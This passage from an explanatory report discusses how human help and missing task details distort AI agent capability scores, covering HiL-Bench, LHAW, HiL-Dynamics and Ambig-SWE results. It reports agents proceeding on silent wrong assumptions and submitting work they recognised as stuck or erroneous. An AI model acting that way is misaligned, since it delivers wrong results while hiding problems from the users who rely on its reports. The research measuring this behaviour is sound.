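Human help can also push a score above the agent's ability. Suppose the person who clears the obstacles also rescues a share g of the runs that would otherwise have failed on the target skill, perhaps by pointing out a faulty entry while reading out a login code. The formula becomes

S = (q + (1 − q)·g) × (r·h + (1 − r)·w)^k

If the agent always asks (r = 1), answers always work (h = 1) and the helper rescues half the failing runs (g = 0.5), the score is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, above the true value of 0.80.

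Help inflates the scores of weaker agents more because they have more failures for a helper to fix. If a helper fixes half of each agent's failures, an agent with a true ability of 0.8 scores 0.9, and one with a true ability of 0.2 scores 0.6. The weaker agent has a quarter of the stronger one's ability but gets two thirds of its score. An evaluator could therefore conclude too early that a model has acquired a dangerous skill, or miss much of the progress between successive models.

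The two errors can also cancel. With the same helper and three obstacles, an agent that asks about 94.5% of the time scores almost exactly 0.80. This score is correct only because the helper happens to add as much as the agent loses by not asking. With a different helper or more obstacles, it would be wrong again.

Kapoor and colleagues note that human intervention often determined whether a run succeeded in earlier open-world evaluations, and they warn that poor records of it can make an agent look more autonomous than it was. A single message can both clear an obstacle and do part of the work, especially when the helper is an expert in the skill being tested, as in research runs with human guidance. A team member who supplies a password is unlikely to improve an app by accident, but a scientist who answers a question about data may well hint at the right analysis.

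### Discounting the help

An evaluator who has helped a model with the target skill can try to subtract the effect of that help afterwards. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to do this for tasks so hard that models rarely or never completed them alone. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024) and found that the estimates were too low.

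The *milestone method* divides a task into stages with a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent at each stage as if it had finished the earlier ones, measures how often it completes that stage, and multiplies the rates. Starting partway through gives the agent a lot of help, but multiplying by its success rates on the earlier stages discounts that help. The method gives a more precise estimate when success is rare. If an agent passes each of two stages one time in twenty, it completes the whole task one time in 400, and a hundred full runs will probably produce no successes. A hundred runs of each stage will produce about five successes per stage, enough for a rough estimate.

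Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten short tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, running each whole task and each stage 100 times. The estimates were good for nine tasks when a full run counted as successful only if the agent passed every stage in order. When any run with the right final answer counted, the true success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval on seven tasks, and the method generally underestimated it. In a scavenger hunt through files, the agent reached the right answer 79% of the time, but the milestone estimate was 39%. The method does not count successes that skip a stage or take the stages in another order, and such successes were possible even in these tasks, which the researchers had chosen for their fixed sequence.

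The estimate also depends on the quality of the work a stage starts from. On a program-editing task with a true success rate of 1%, the estimate was 0.1% when the second stage started from the model's own poor earlier work, and 4.3% when it started from a solution written by a person. The person's solution made the second stage easier, and the multiplication didn't correct for that advantage.

The *expert best-of-N* method gives help at every step. The model produces N possible next actions, and the evaluator ranks them by how likely the model was to produce them. A human expert picks the first one that would make progress. If that is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i+1)), which is a half for the first action, a sixth for the second and a twelfth for the third. The idea is that an expert who goes further down the list supplies more information.

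The flaw in expert best-of-N is that even the easiest step halves the estimate. In one trivial task, the agent had to submit the number 1, double it, submit the result and so on for eight steps. GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded 96% of the time, but the method's estimate was 0.4%, the result of eight halvings. The method underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, even though Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of the average, which should have raised the estimates. However, they ran it only three times per task.

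The researchers argue that no conversion table could turn these scores into success rates. If someone adds trivial steps to an easy task, its discount grows until it equals that of a hard task, though the agent still completes the easy one nearly every time. The same score would then correspond to two very different success rates. This argument doesn't depend on the models tested, which are now obsolete. The researchers also tried having the expert count how many of the proposed actions would make progress, so that an easy step adds almost no discount. This gave 0.98 on the doubling task, close to the true rate, but 0.24 on a task about volumes of freon, which the agent answered correctly 91% of the time.

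More recently, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used milestone results to study repeated attempts. On one of the four-stage tasks in the DeepMind study, two Gemini models had failed all ten unguided runs at every stage. The researchers calculated how many attempts an agent with that record could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a stage as one attempt. The limit is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Restarting a crashed agent with its work intact brings it closer to the second case without telling it anything about the task. The calculation assumes that the agent never does better in real use than it did from the prepared starting points, which the test can't confirm.

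All these discounts are meant for help with the target skill, and applying them to help with incidental obstacles would again understate the agent's ability. Suppose the bookkeeping agent, with a true ability of 0.8, asks for three login codes, and the evaluator applies the smallest expert best-of-N discount, one half, for each. The estimate falls to 0.10, barely above the 0.07 for the agent that seldom asked.

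## Benchmarks that remove information from the task

An evaluator can test how much missing information lowers an agent's score by taking a task the agent normally completes, deleting a detail it needs, and seeing whether it asks for that detail. The agent's score on the complete task measures its ability. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that produces training data and tests for AI developers, published two studies of this kind in 2026. In both, scores fell steeply when details were missing, and most agents recovered only part of the loss when they could ask.

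### How HiL-Bench works

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks. Half come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent has to fix reported issues in large, real code repositories, and half come from BIRD, where it answers a plain-English question by writing a database query in SQL. The researchers picked tasks that leading models usually solved with complete instructions, so that later failures would probably come from the missing details.

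Human specialists then put three to five gaps, which the researchers call *blockers*, into each task. About 42% of the 1,131 blockers are missing facts, as when a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't say how quick. Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", which people would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California schools that names southern ones.

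Every blocker had to be realistic, fit the task, and make the result wrong if the agent ignored it. It also needed one exact answer that the agent couldn't find in its files, guess, or learn by resolving another blocker. The researchers rejected common defaults such as port 8080, because an experienced developer would try those anyway. They discarded a task if the reference models solved it more than 5% of the time without asking, or if no model solved it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

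Most blockers become visible only once the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about roughly 60% of the blockers in the SQL tasks when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it could read only the request.

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human(), but the replies come from Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model with a list of the blockers and their answers. If a question targets a blocker, the model returns the answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". It treats very broad questions as irrelevant, and it answers only one part of a question that covers several blockers. It recognised 91% of the questions that human labels marked as valid. The researchers added more phrasings for tasks where it did badly.

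A real colleague would probably be more forgiving than this answerer, whose strictness lowers the agents' scores. She could ask what a vague question meant, or answer three questions in one message. But the answerer is also always available and never wrong about what the client wants, which raises the scores.

Each agent attempts the tasks under three conditions. With *full information*, it gets all the answers at the start. With *no tool*, it gets the incomplete task and has nobody to ask. With *the tool available*, it gets the incomplete task and decides for itself when to ask. According to Scale Labs' description of the benchmark, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the prompt states that a knowledgeable human is available and that the agent should ask when it can't resolve something from its environment. The description mentions no penalty like the App Store run's for unnecessary requests.

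### The scores, and how quickly they changed

The main result is *pass@3*, the share of tasks an agent solves in at least one of three separate runs. This is usually higher than the single-run success rate. An agent that solves each task half the time would have a pass@3 of 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%.

In the April 2026 results, the four models tested had a pass@3 of 75–89% with full information, 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask, and close to zero without the tool for asking. The near-zero scores were expected because the researchers had removed any tasks that the reference models could often solve without asking.

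The fall was especially large on software tasks. The version of *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* that Scale hosts gives these pass@3 scores:

| Model (April 2026) | SQL, full information | SQL, tool available | Software, full information | Software, tool available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
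| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

In another version of the paper, the pass rates differ by up to about five points, which is small compared with the gaps. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that agents do worse on software tasks because they know a lot about general engineering practice and so fill in missing details with the usual choice, even when the client wanted something else. It is easier to notice when a database task lacks a business rule.

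By 5 June 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, had the highest combined score on Scale's leaderboard, at 27.67%. The margin of error was about five points, so it was not clearly better than Claude Opus 4.6, at 24.33%. By 22 October, Scale Labs listed Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 66.89% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.32%. If these are combined pass@3 scores, as in June, Muse Wonder 1.0 did about as well when it had to ask for missing details as the April models did when given every detail.

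The leaderboard scores show that the April results are a poor guide to the best current models. An evaluator who added 50 points to a new model's score because Claude Opus 4.6 had lost that much would overcorrect badly. The size of the remaining gap can't be worked out from the leaderboard scores, because these newer models might also score higher than the April models with full information.

It's less clear why the scores rose. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) advertises that the models ask for clarification when they need it and check before doing anything important, so Meta evidently cared about this behaviour. But two thirds of the HiL-Bench tasks are public, and a developer could train on them or on similar ones. Scale Labs says it lists a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts, but that is hard to guarantee for public tasks. Meta also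 bought a large minority stake in Scale AI in 2025. The October scores would be more convincing if an outside group reran the evaluation on private tasks.

### Question precision, blocker recall and Ask-F1

A pass rate can't distinguish an agent that asks three good questions from one that asks fifty and happens to hit every blocker. Elfeki and colleagues therefore measure the questions as well. *Question precision* is the share of an agent's questions that target a real blocker. *Blocker recall* is the share of blockers that its questions resolve. *Ask-F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

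Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the tasks contain 20 blockers. A cautious agent asks five questions and resolves four blockers, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.2. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 1.0, or 0.32. Another agent asks 40 questions and resolves 16 blockers, so its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 0.8. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.53.

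The ordinary averages would be 0.5 and 0.6. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so an agent can't earn a good score by asking about everything. Elfeki and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers and scores 0.145.

Ask-F1 treats precision and recall symmetrically, so it can't show whether an agent asks too much or too little. An agent with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.8 would score 0.32, the same as the cautious agent, although it resolves four times as many blockers. Evaluators worried about underelicitation should look at recall first, because an unresolved blocker makes the agent fail, while a wasted question only takes up someone's time.

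The figures in Scale's copy of the paper show how far the two measures can diverge from the pass rate:

| Model (April 2026) | SQL recall | SQL precision | SQL Ask-F1 | Software recall | Software precision | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
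| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 and the highest pass rate. It asked 4.7 questions per task, while the other models asked fewer than three. Many of its questions were not about the missing information, which lowers Ask-F1 but doesn't make the finished code worse.

Recall accounts for much of Claude's drop on the SQL tasks. Claude's recall is 61%, and an agent that independently resolves each blocker at that rate would resolve all four blockers in a typical task in about 14% of runs. It would have a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three runs, which is close to Claude's pass@3 of 39%. The same calculation doesn't fit GPT-5.4. Its recall of 23% would give a pass@3 of less than 1%, but its actual pass@3 is 17%. Probably its successful questions clustered in particular tasks or runs, or it guessed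 some answers correctly.

### How the agents failed

Elfeki and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and people checked samples of its labels. Each model family tended to fail in its own way, most clearly on the SQL tasks.

The GPT models usually proceeded on a wrong assumption. They asked only 1.0 to 1.7 questions per SQL task, although a typical task contained four blockers. In one run, GPT-5.4 had read that a column didn't exist in the production database but still used it in a query. The option to ask hardly changed how these models failed, because they seldom detected that information was missing.

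Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more often on SQL tasks, 6.6 times on average, but many of its questions were too broad for the answerer. Without the tool for asking questions, 56% of its tool-use failures came from never taking the critical step, such as running the query. That share fell to 18% when the model could ask, but most of the remaining failures were wrong actions.

Claude Opus 4.6 often explored for a long time without running the query it needed. It also sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues report that this happened in 45% of its "alignment" failures, their term for runs in which an agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up.

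That percentage represents nine of 20 SQL runs in which Claude had nobody to ask for help. When the tool was available, the share was 40%, or eight of another 20 runs. Those eight are better evidence of reluctance because the agent had recognised a problem, could have asked about it, and submitted anyway, but they are too few to show how common this is.

An evaluator needs a different remedy for each of these failures. An agent that notices a gap and keeps quiet might ask about it if the prompt encourages questions. An agent that doesn't notice the gap has no particular question to ask, even with that encouragement. An agent that asks vague questions needs to learn to word them better or to have a more patient person answer them.

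### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues also tested whether training could improve these habits. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some actions and penalises it for others. Each question that targeted a new blocker earned 0.3 points, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end of a run, the model also received points equal to the fraction of blockers it had discovered, up to one point.

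These rewards strongly favour asking. In a task with four blockers, discovering one more earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end. A question is therefore worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of uncovering a blocker, the point at which the expected gain (0.55 × 0.15) roughly equals the expected loss (0.1 × 0.85). A busy client might want the agent to be far more certain before interrupting.

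The researchers trained the model separately on 120 SQL tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. On SQL, Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and pass@3 from 11% to 24%. On software, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and pass@3 from 1% to 7%. With only 30 test tasks of each kind, the pass@3 gains amount to about four SQL tasks and two software tasks, so the improvement in asking is much better established than the improvement in task completion.

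Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. The model trained only on software reached an Ask-F1 of 30% on SQL, and the one trained only on SQL reached 12% on software. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve.

The model could instead have learned that something is always missing and that this tool supplies it, since tasks of both kinds always contained three to five blockers and used the same answerer. The rise in precision is some evidence against this, because it means the questions became better targeted. Testing the model on tasks with nothing missing would help to separate the explanations, because a model that had only learned to expect gaps would keep asking questions, while one that could recognise them would ask few.

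### Removing details automatically

Two months before HiL-Bench, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) published *LHAW*, which describes a method for removing task details automatically, so that researchers can apply it to many benchmarks. They applied it to SWE-Bench Pro, to MCP-Atlas, which tests how agents choose and use software tools, and to TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm.

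First, a language model reads the complete instructions and marks details that could be removed. A detail can concern the goal, the rules for reaching it, the files or data to use, or background knowledge. The model scores each detail on how badly a wrong value would damage the result and on how easily an agent could guess the correct one. Details that are important and hard to guess get the highest priority for removal.

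Next, the model rewrites the instructions without one or two of the details. A request to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with an exact colour code, might become a request to change their colour. The method can also replace a detail with vague wording, such as "a specific shade of blue". On TheAgentCompany, vague wording lowered scores more than deletion did. Gemini 3 Flash had a pass@3 of 19% with vague wording and 30% with deletion. Pu and colleagues suggest that an agent may notice an obvious gap but assume it has understood a vague phrase. They used deletion for the final test set.

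The researchers decide whether a missing detail mattered by running agents without it several times and looking at the results:

- If every run fails, the missing detail is *outcome-critical*.
- If some runs succeed but the results vary, it is *divergent*.
- If every run succeeds, it is *benign*.
- If every run fails in the same way, a language model checks whether the agent correctly did what the new wording asked. If so, the rewrite has produced a *new task*, and the researchers discard it. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" without the ages is a complete request for all users.

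This is a better test than asking a person or a model whether an instruction looks ambiguous, but it depends on which agents the researchers run and how often. If an agent guesses a missing detail correctly one time in five, it will still fail all three of its runs about half the time, making the detail look outcome-critical. The results also show that one agent can manage without a detail that another needs. On the outcome-critical SWE-Bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%.

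### What asking gained and what it cost

Pu and colleagues gave agents 285 incomplete tasks, with and without a simulated user who knew the missing details. Asking recovered more than half the loss on MCP-Atlas but much less elsewhere. Averaged over the models, pass@3 was:

| Benchmark | Complete task | Details removed | Details removed, agent can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
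| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The scores in the first column are probably a little too high to serve as a baseline. For two of the benchmarks, the researchers kept only tasks that certain models had already solved at least once in three runs, and some of those successes were presumably lucky. The three models they used to select the SWE-Bench Pro tasks had each solved every task during selection, but scored between 88% and 96% on the complete versions. Some of the drop in the second column might therefore have appeared even if no information had been removed.

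The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its runs, and its pass@3 rose from 69% to 91%, slightly above its score on the complete tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Sonnet asked in more than 70% of its runs on the other two benchmarks, so it wasn't reluctant to ask in general. Like the HiL-Bench results, this suggests that agents are especially likely to rely on their own assumptions when they write code.

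Asking more questions didn't always help. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs but gained only 6.5 points. On the 20 MCP-Atlas tasks where the missing detail was benign, meaning the agent already had enough information, its score fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask. That is a difference of two tasks and may be chance, but there is no sign that asking helped on these tasks.

Pu and colleagues divided the gain by the number of questions to account for the burden on the user. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions, gaining 0.07 points per question compared with 0.17 for Sonnet.

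The researchers also varied what the prompt told Sonnet about the user. In one version, the user was sitting with the agent and waiting for questions, and the agent was told not to guess. In another, the user was available but working on other tasks. In a third, the user was a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure. Over 300 runs with each prompt, the agent asked the waiting user 266 questions, the available user 241 and the executive 124. It completed an average of 64.9%, 63.1% and 56.0% of the checkpoints, or intermediate goals, respectively.

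The App Store experiment lacked this comparison. The model, the tasks and the missing details stayed the same, and a few sentences about the user's time changed the score by nearly nine points. The warning about the busy executive made the agent choose its questions more carefully, since each one gained more on average, but it also stopped the agent from asking some questions it needed to ask. The App Store team worded its instruction differently, so the size of the effect may not be the same there.

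The nine-point change is also much smaller than the total loss. On complete tasks, Sonnet reached 82.8% of checkpoints, about 18 points more than it did even when the user was waiting for its questions. A more encouraging prompt recovered some of its performance, but most of the remaining shortfall must have had other causes, such as missing information it didn't notice, poor questions or answers it misunderstood.

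### Is asking well part of capability?

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that poor judgement holds the agents back. In their blog post *HiL-Bench* (2026), they call the gap "a training problem, not a capability problem". They reason that the agents solve most tasks when they have all the details, and that they have a working tool for getting missing ones, so their failures must come from not knowing when to use the tool.

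This rules out the possibility that the agents can't write the code or the query. But knowing when to ask is arguably a capability too. To see that "quick pit stops" needs a definition, an agent has to understand the question, check the database and realise that no standard threshold applies. Some models do this much better than others. An analyst who regularly delivered the wrong figures because she hadn't checked what the client meant would not be considered fully competent, even if she wrote good SQL.

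The training experiment doesn't settle the matter, although Elfeki and colleagues treat it as evidence for their view. Training also improves coding and mathematics, which are capabilities, so improvement from training doesn't show that asking well isn't one. The researchers also describe well-judged asking as "an additional skill", which is close to the objector's claim.

The answer depends on which of the three readings of a success rate the evaluator is using. If the evaluator wants to know the best an agent can do with reasonable support, the full-information score is the natural choice, and Elfeki and colleagues are right that the lower score understates the agent's ability to write code. But in the full-information condition, the agent doesn't have to find out what is missing. Finding such gaps is part of running a whole project, so the full-information score overstates the agent's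 ability to do that.

The objector has the better case when it comes to average performance. A customer who gets the wrong figures doesn't benefit from the agent's unused ability to produce the right ones. The score with the tool available is the relevant one if the customer's product has a similar prompt and somebody to answer the agent's questions.

The no-tool score is weak evidence of what an agent can do without human involvement, because the researchers chose blockers that nobody could overcome without an answer. Even an agent with perfect judgement could only have reported that the task was impossible. An agent outside human control might also never face such blockers, since most of them concern a client's unstated wishes and an agent pursuing its own goals has no client to satisfy.

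These gaps also include failures that reluctance doesn't cause. To benefit from the tool, an agent has to notice that information is missing, decide to ask, word the question well enough for the answerer, and use the reply correctly. Reluctance affects only the decision to ask. The difference between the full-information score and the score with the tool depends on all four steps, so it overstates what an evaluator could recover by making the agent more willing to ask.

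HiL-Bench also tests only gaps that leave the agent able to continue. The agent can always write some code or run some query, so it never meets an obstacle like the bookkeeping agent's login page. An agent that misses most of HiL-Bench's blockers might still ask for help when it can't continue at all. Trinh, Luu and colleagues have since rerun HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools, which changes the scaffold but not the kind of gap.

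### Planted gaps and real ones

Every HiL-Bench task contains at least three gaps that the agent can't fill by guessing or by looking up the answer. Real instructions also leave out many details, but a competent worker can often find them, guess them or do without them. HiL-Bench deliberately excludes gaps of that kind in order to measure whether agents ask when they must. This makes it a more precise test of asking, but its scores don't describe how agents perform on typical work.

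The *LHAW* results show how much this kind of selection can matter. When Pu and colleagues deleted details from the TheAgentCompany tasks, 69 of the 233 incomplete versions were divergent or benign, meaning that agents sometimes or always succeeded without asking. A language model had first looked for details that were important and hard to guess, so the share would probably be higher for details that people omit by accident. The researchers then chose the final mixture themselves, which for MCP-Atlas, for example, was 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign tasks. The average loss of 52 points on that benchmark therefore reflects their mixture as well as the agents' behaviour.

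The estimated loss depends on how often tasks are missing information. Suppose an agent scores 80% on complete tasks and 24% on tasks with gaps like those in HiL-Bench, roughly as Claude Opus 4.6 did in April 2026. Its average score would fall by 56 points if every task had such gaps, but by only 5.6 points, to 74.4% (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 24), if one task in ten did.

Neither study measured how often such gaps occur in real work. Elfeki and colleagues say that silent wrong assumptions are a key cause of a failure rate above 90% in companies' trials of agents, but they cite CRMArena-Pro, which is a benchmark of simulated business tasks, not a survey of such trials. Gaps may well be more common in long projects, which have more facts to leave out. An evaluator could get a better estimate by having people complete a random sample of real requests and recording how often they had to ask the client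 a question.

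## How prompts and tools change what agents ask

Elfeki and colleagues ran HiL-Bench in SWE-Agent, a research scaffold, but most people use coding agents in finished products. These products come with their makers' instructions and often their own tools for asking the user questions. In a May 2026 study called HiL-Dynamics, Trinh and colleagues reran HiL-Bench tasks in four such products, then rewrote the instructions to encourage questions. Rewriting the instructions and adding a new question tool raised one agent's success rate from 7% to 53%, while another's rose only from 3% to 15%.

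### Four coding products, before and after tuning

| Product | Model | Built-in tool for asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | AskUserQuestion |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | requestUserInput |
| Antigravity | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ask_question |
| OpenCode | GLM 5.1 | None, so the researchers added one like HiL-Bench's |

With the default instructions, the agents seldom asked questions. Codex averaged half a question per attempt. Tasks had an average of 3.8 gaps and each question got one answer, so Codex could have closed at most about one gap in eight. Its pass@3 was 7%, and Claude Code's was 3%.

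The products were partly responsible. Trinh and colleagues found that some of the scaffolds strongly discouraged or blocked questions once the agent had moved from planning to writing code. Agents discover most of the gaps in HiL-Bench only after starting work, when these scaffolds made it hardest to ask about them. An evaluator who looked only at the score could easily blame the model for a restriction in the scaffold.

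The researchers then gave every agent a guidance file on when to ask and how to word a question, and repeated the advice in the system prompt. The three agents that had a built-in question tool also got a second one, modelled on HiL-Bench's, and used it much more than the built-in one. Trinh and colleagues suggest that agents are more willing to use tools that a user has added. But the researchers introduced the new tool and the guidance together, and the new tool lacked the old one's restrictions, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

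Smaller wording changes affected agents differently. The guidance at first let agents skip a question if they could answer it from the project's code. When the researchers replaced this with a rule that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough", Claude Code's pass@3 rose by 22%. This must be a relative gain, since its best score was 15%. The same rule did not help Codex, which by then was asking about as much as it could.

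In another version, the researchers kept the strict rule and added that the agent *must* ask and would fail the task if it didn't. With this version, Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt and reached 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and reached 12%. Some guidance that helped one product lowered scores in another, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that each product needs its own tuning.

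The jump in Codex's score is strong evidence that a default set-up can hide a lot of ability. The tuned score is weaker evidence of how Codex would do elsewhere. The warning that an agent would fail without asking was true on HiL-Bench but would be false for most ordinary jobs, and an agent that believed it would presumably ask needless questions even when its instructions were complete. Similarly, the rule against inferring answers from the code does little harm on HiL-Bench, where the missing answers never appear in the files, but it would be a handicap in a real company, where many of them do.

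The tuned agent must have wasted some questions even on HiL-Bench. If its tasks were typical of the benchmark, at least 0.9 of its 4.7 questions per attempt, about a fifth, closed no new gap. The true share is probably higher, because Codex still failed all three attempts at 47% of the tasks. Trinh and colleagues consider wasted questions a lesser problem than the gaps the agents never asked about.

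The scaffold also changed when the agents asked. GPT-5.5 asked early in SWE-Agent but explored the code first in Codex. With the tuned guidance, it still explored first but asked more overall. It also failed differently, checking its work far less in SWE-Agent and often submitting work despite visible errors in Codex. How often an agent asks in one scaffold is therefore a poor guide to how often it asks in another. Claude Opus 4.7 may be an example. It scored 28% on Scale's public leaderboard for HiL-Bench, nearly twice its best result in Claude Code, although the two figures may cover different tasks.

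### How strongly the prompt encourages questions

HiL-Dynamics changed guidance and tools together, and it used only tasks with something missing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) varied only the wording of the prompt and also included tasks with nothing missing, so it could count needless questions as well as missed ones.

They started from the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, each of which asks an agent to fix a reported problem in a real Python project. People had already screened these reports to make sure that they contained enough information. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then wrote a short summary of each report that left out the crucial details. The agents worked in a scaffold called OpenHands and received either the full report or the summary. The researchers recorded whether they asked the user anything, under three wordings:

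- *Neutral*: ask if anything is unclear, and otherwise go ahead "without asking unnecessary questions".
- *Moderate*: check carefully first, and skip questions only when "absolutely sure all details are complete".
- *Strong*: success depends on having every relevant detail, even minor ambiguities matter, and questions take priority.

The table gives the share of summaries the agent failed to ask about ("missed") and the share of full reports it asked about anyway ("needless").

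| Model | Missed: neutral | Missed: moderate | Missed: strong | Needless: neutral | Needless: moderate | Needless: strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 42% | 18% | 8% | 10% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0% | 24% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 90% | 66% | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 83% | 94% | 30% | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 9% | 6% | 46% | 95% | 93% |
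| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Moderate encouragement nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 3.5's missed questions but led it to ask some needless ones, and strong encouragement only added more needless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, strong encouragement reduced both kinds of error. Llama 3.1 went from asking about roughly half the tasks to asking about nearly all of them, whether or not anything was missing. DeepSeek-V2 asked less the more the researchers encouraged it, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked.

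No single wording was best for every model. The strong wording drew out Sonnet 4's best performance and DeepSeek-V2's worst, so a ranking of all six models under it would partly reflect how each responded to that wording.

The agents would probably make more errors on subtler gaps than these rates suggest. The summaries kept less than a fifth of the original words on average, and real vague reports tend to include more error messages and snippets of code. A model could do well here by asking whenever a report was short. On the other hand, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions in the first three turns, so they would have recorded a miss for an agent that discovered a gap later and asked about it. All six models are now old, but the finding that models differ widely in how they respond to the same sentence is likely to last.

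Vijayvargiya and colleagues didn't compare the three wordings on how many tasks the agents solved. They measured task success in a separate experiment that required the agents to ask the user questions. GPT-4o played the user and had the full report. When Claude Sonnet 4 had only a summary but could ask questions, it solved 89% as many tasks as it did with the full report. For DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1, the figures were 59% and 54%. All the models solved significantly more tasks than they did with a summary and nobody to ask, up to 74% more.

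Encouraging Qwen 3 Coder to ask questions had no effect, so the researchers added a phase in which it could output only questions and had to wait for answers. It then asked 6.0 questions per task, more than any other model and 50% more than Claude Sonnet 4. It was therefore able to think of questions, even though it asked none under the three prompt wordings. Evaluators can use a compulsory phase like this to find out whether an agent that never asks would benefit from asking.

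Asking more questions didn't make Qwen a better collaborator. It often asked at once about details it could have found in the code, whereas the Claude Sonnet models looked first and asked about what they couldn't find. When the user told Qwen which files to change, it searched for them anyway. It solved 52% of the tasks in which the user named the files and 55% of the others. The two groups contained different tasks, so the information may not have hurt, but it evidently didn't help much.

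### Instructions to keep going

Developers were publishing advice on how to make agents ask less while these researchers were trying to do the opposite. In April 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide* recommended opening every agent prompt with a reminder to "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved". It also recommended reminders to use tools instead of guessing and to plan before each step.

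OpenAI reported that the three reminders together raised GPT-4.1's score on its internal version of SWE-bench Verified by "close to 20%". It didn't give a separate figure for persistence, but it found that prompting for explicit plans added 4%. Its full benchmark prompt also included the sentence "You already have everything you need to solve this problem". That fairly described SWE-bench Verified, because of the screening, but it would be false on any task in HiL-Bench.

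In an example from the same guide, GPT-4.1 received this prompt and a bug report that consisted only of the misspelt word "Typerror". It replied that the report was too vague to start debugging and listed what it needed, including the exact error message and where the error occurred. Then it began searching the project folder. Searching was a sensible first step, but if the folder had held no trace of the error, the model would have had no way to ask that the prompt approved.

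OpenAI recommends stronger wording for GPT-5, which its *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* describes as sometimes "overly deferential" when it works as an agent. The suggested instructions, which also appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* (2025), include the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The agent should instead choose the most reasonable assumption, carry on, and record the assumption for the user to read afterwards. OpenAI reported no measurements of the instructions' effect.

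Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had tested GPT-5 before its release and also wanted fewer interruptions. It told the model to "almost never ask the user whether to proceed with a plan" and instead make the changes for the user to accept or reject. This is reasonable in a code editor, where rejecting a change takes one click, but a wrong assumption about an outgoing payment is harder to undo. OpenAI recognised this and advised developers to make an agent quicker to ask before using a checkout or deleting a file than before running a search.

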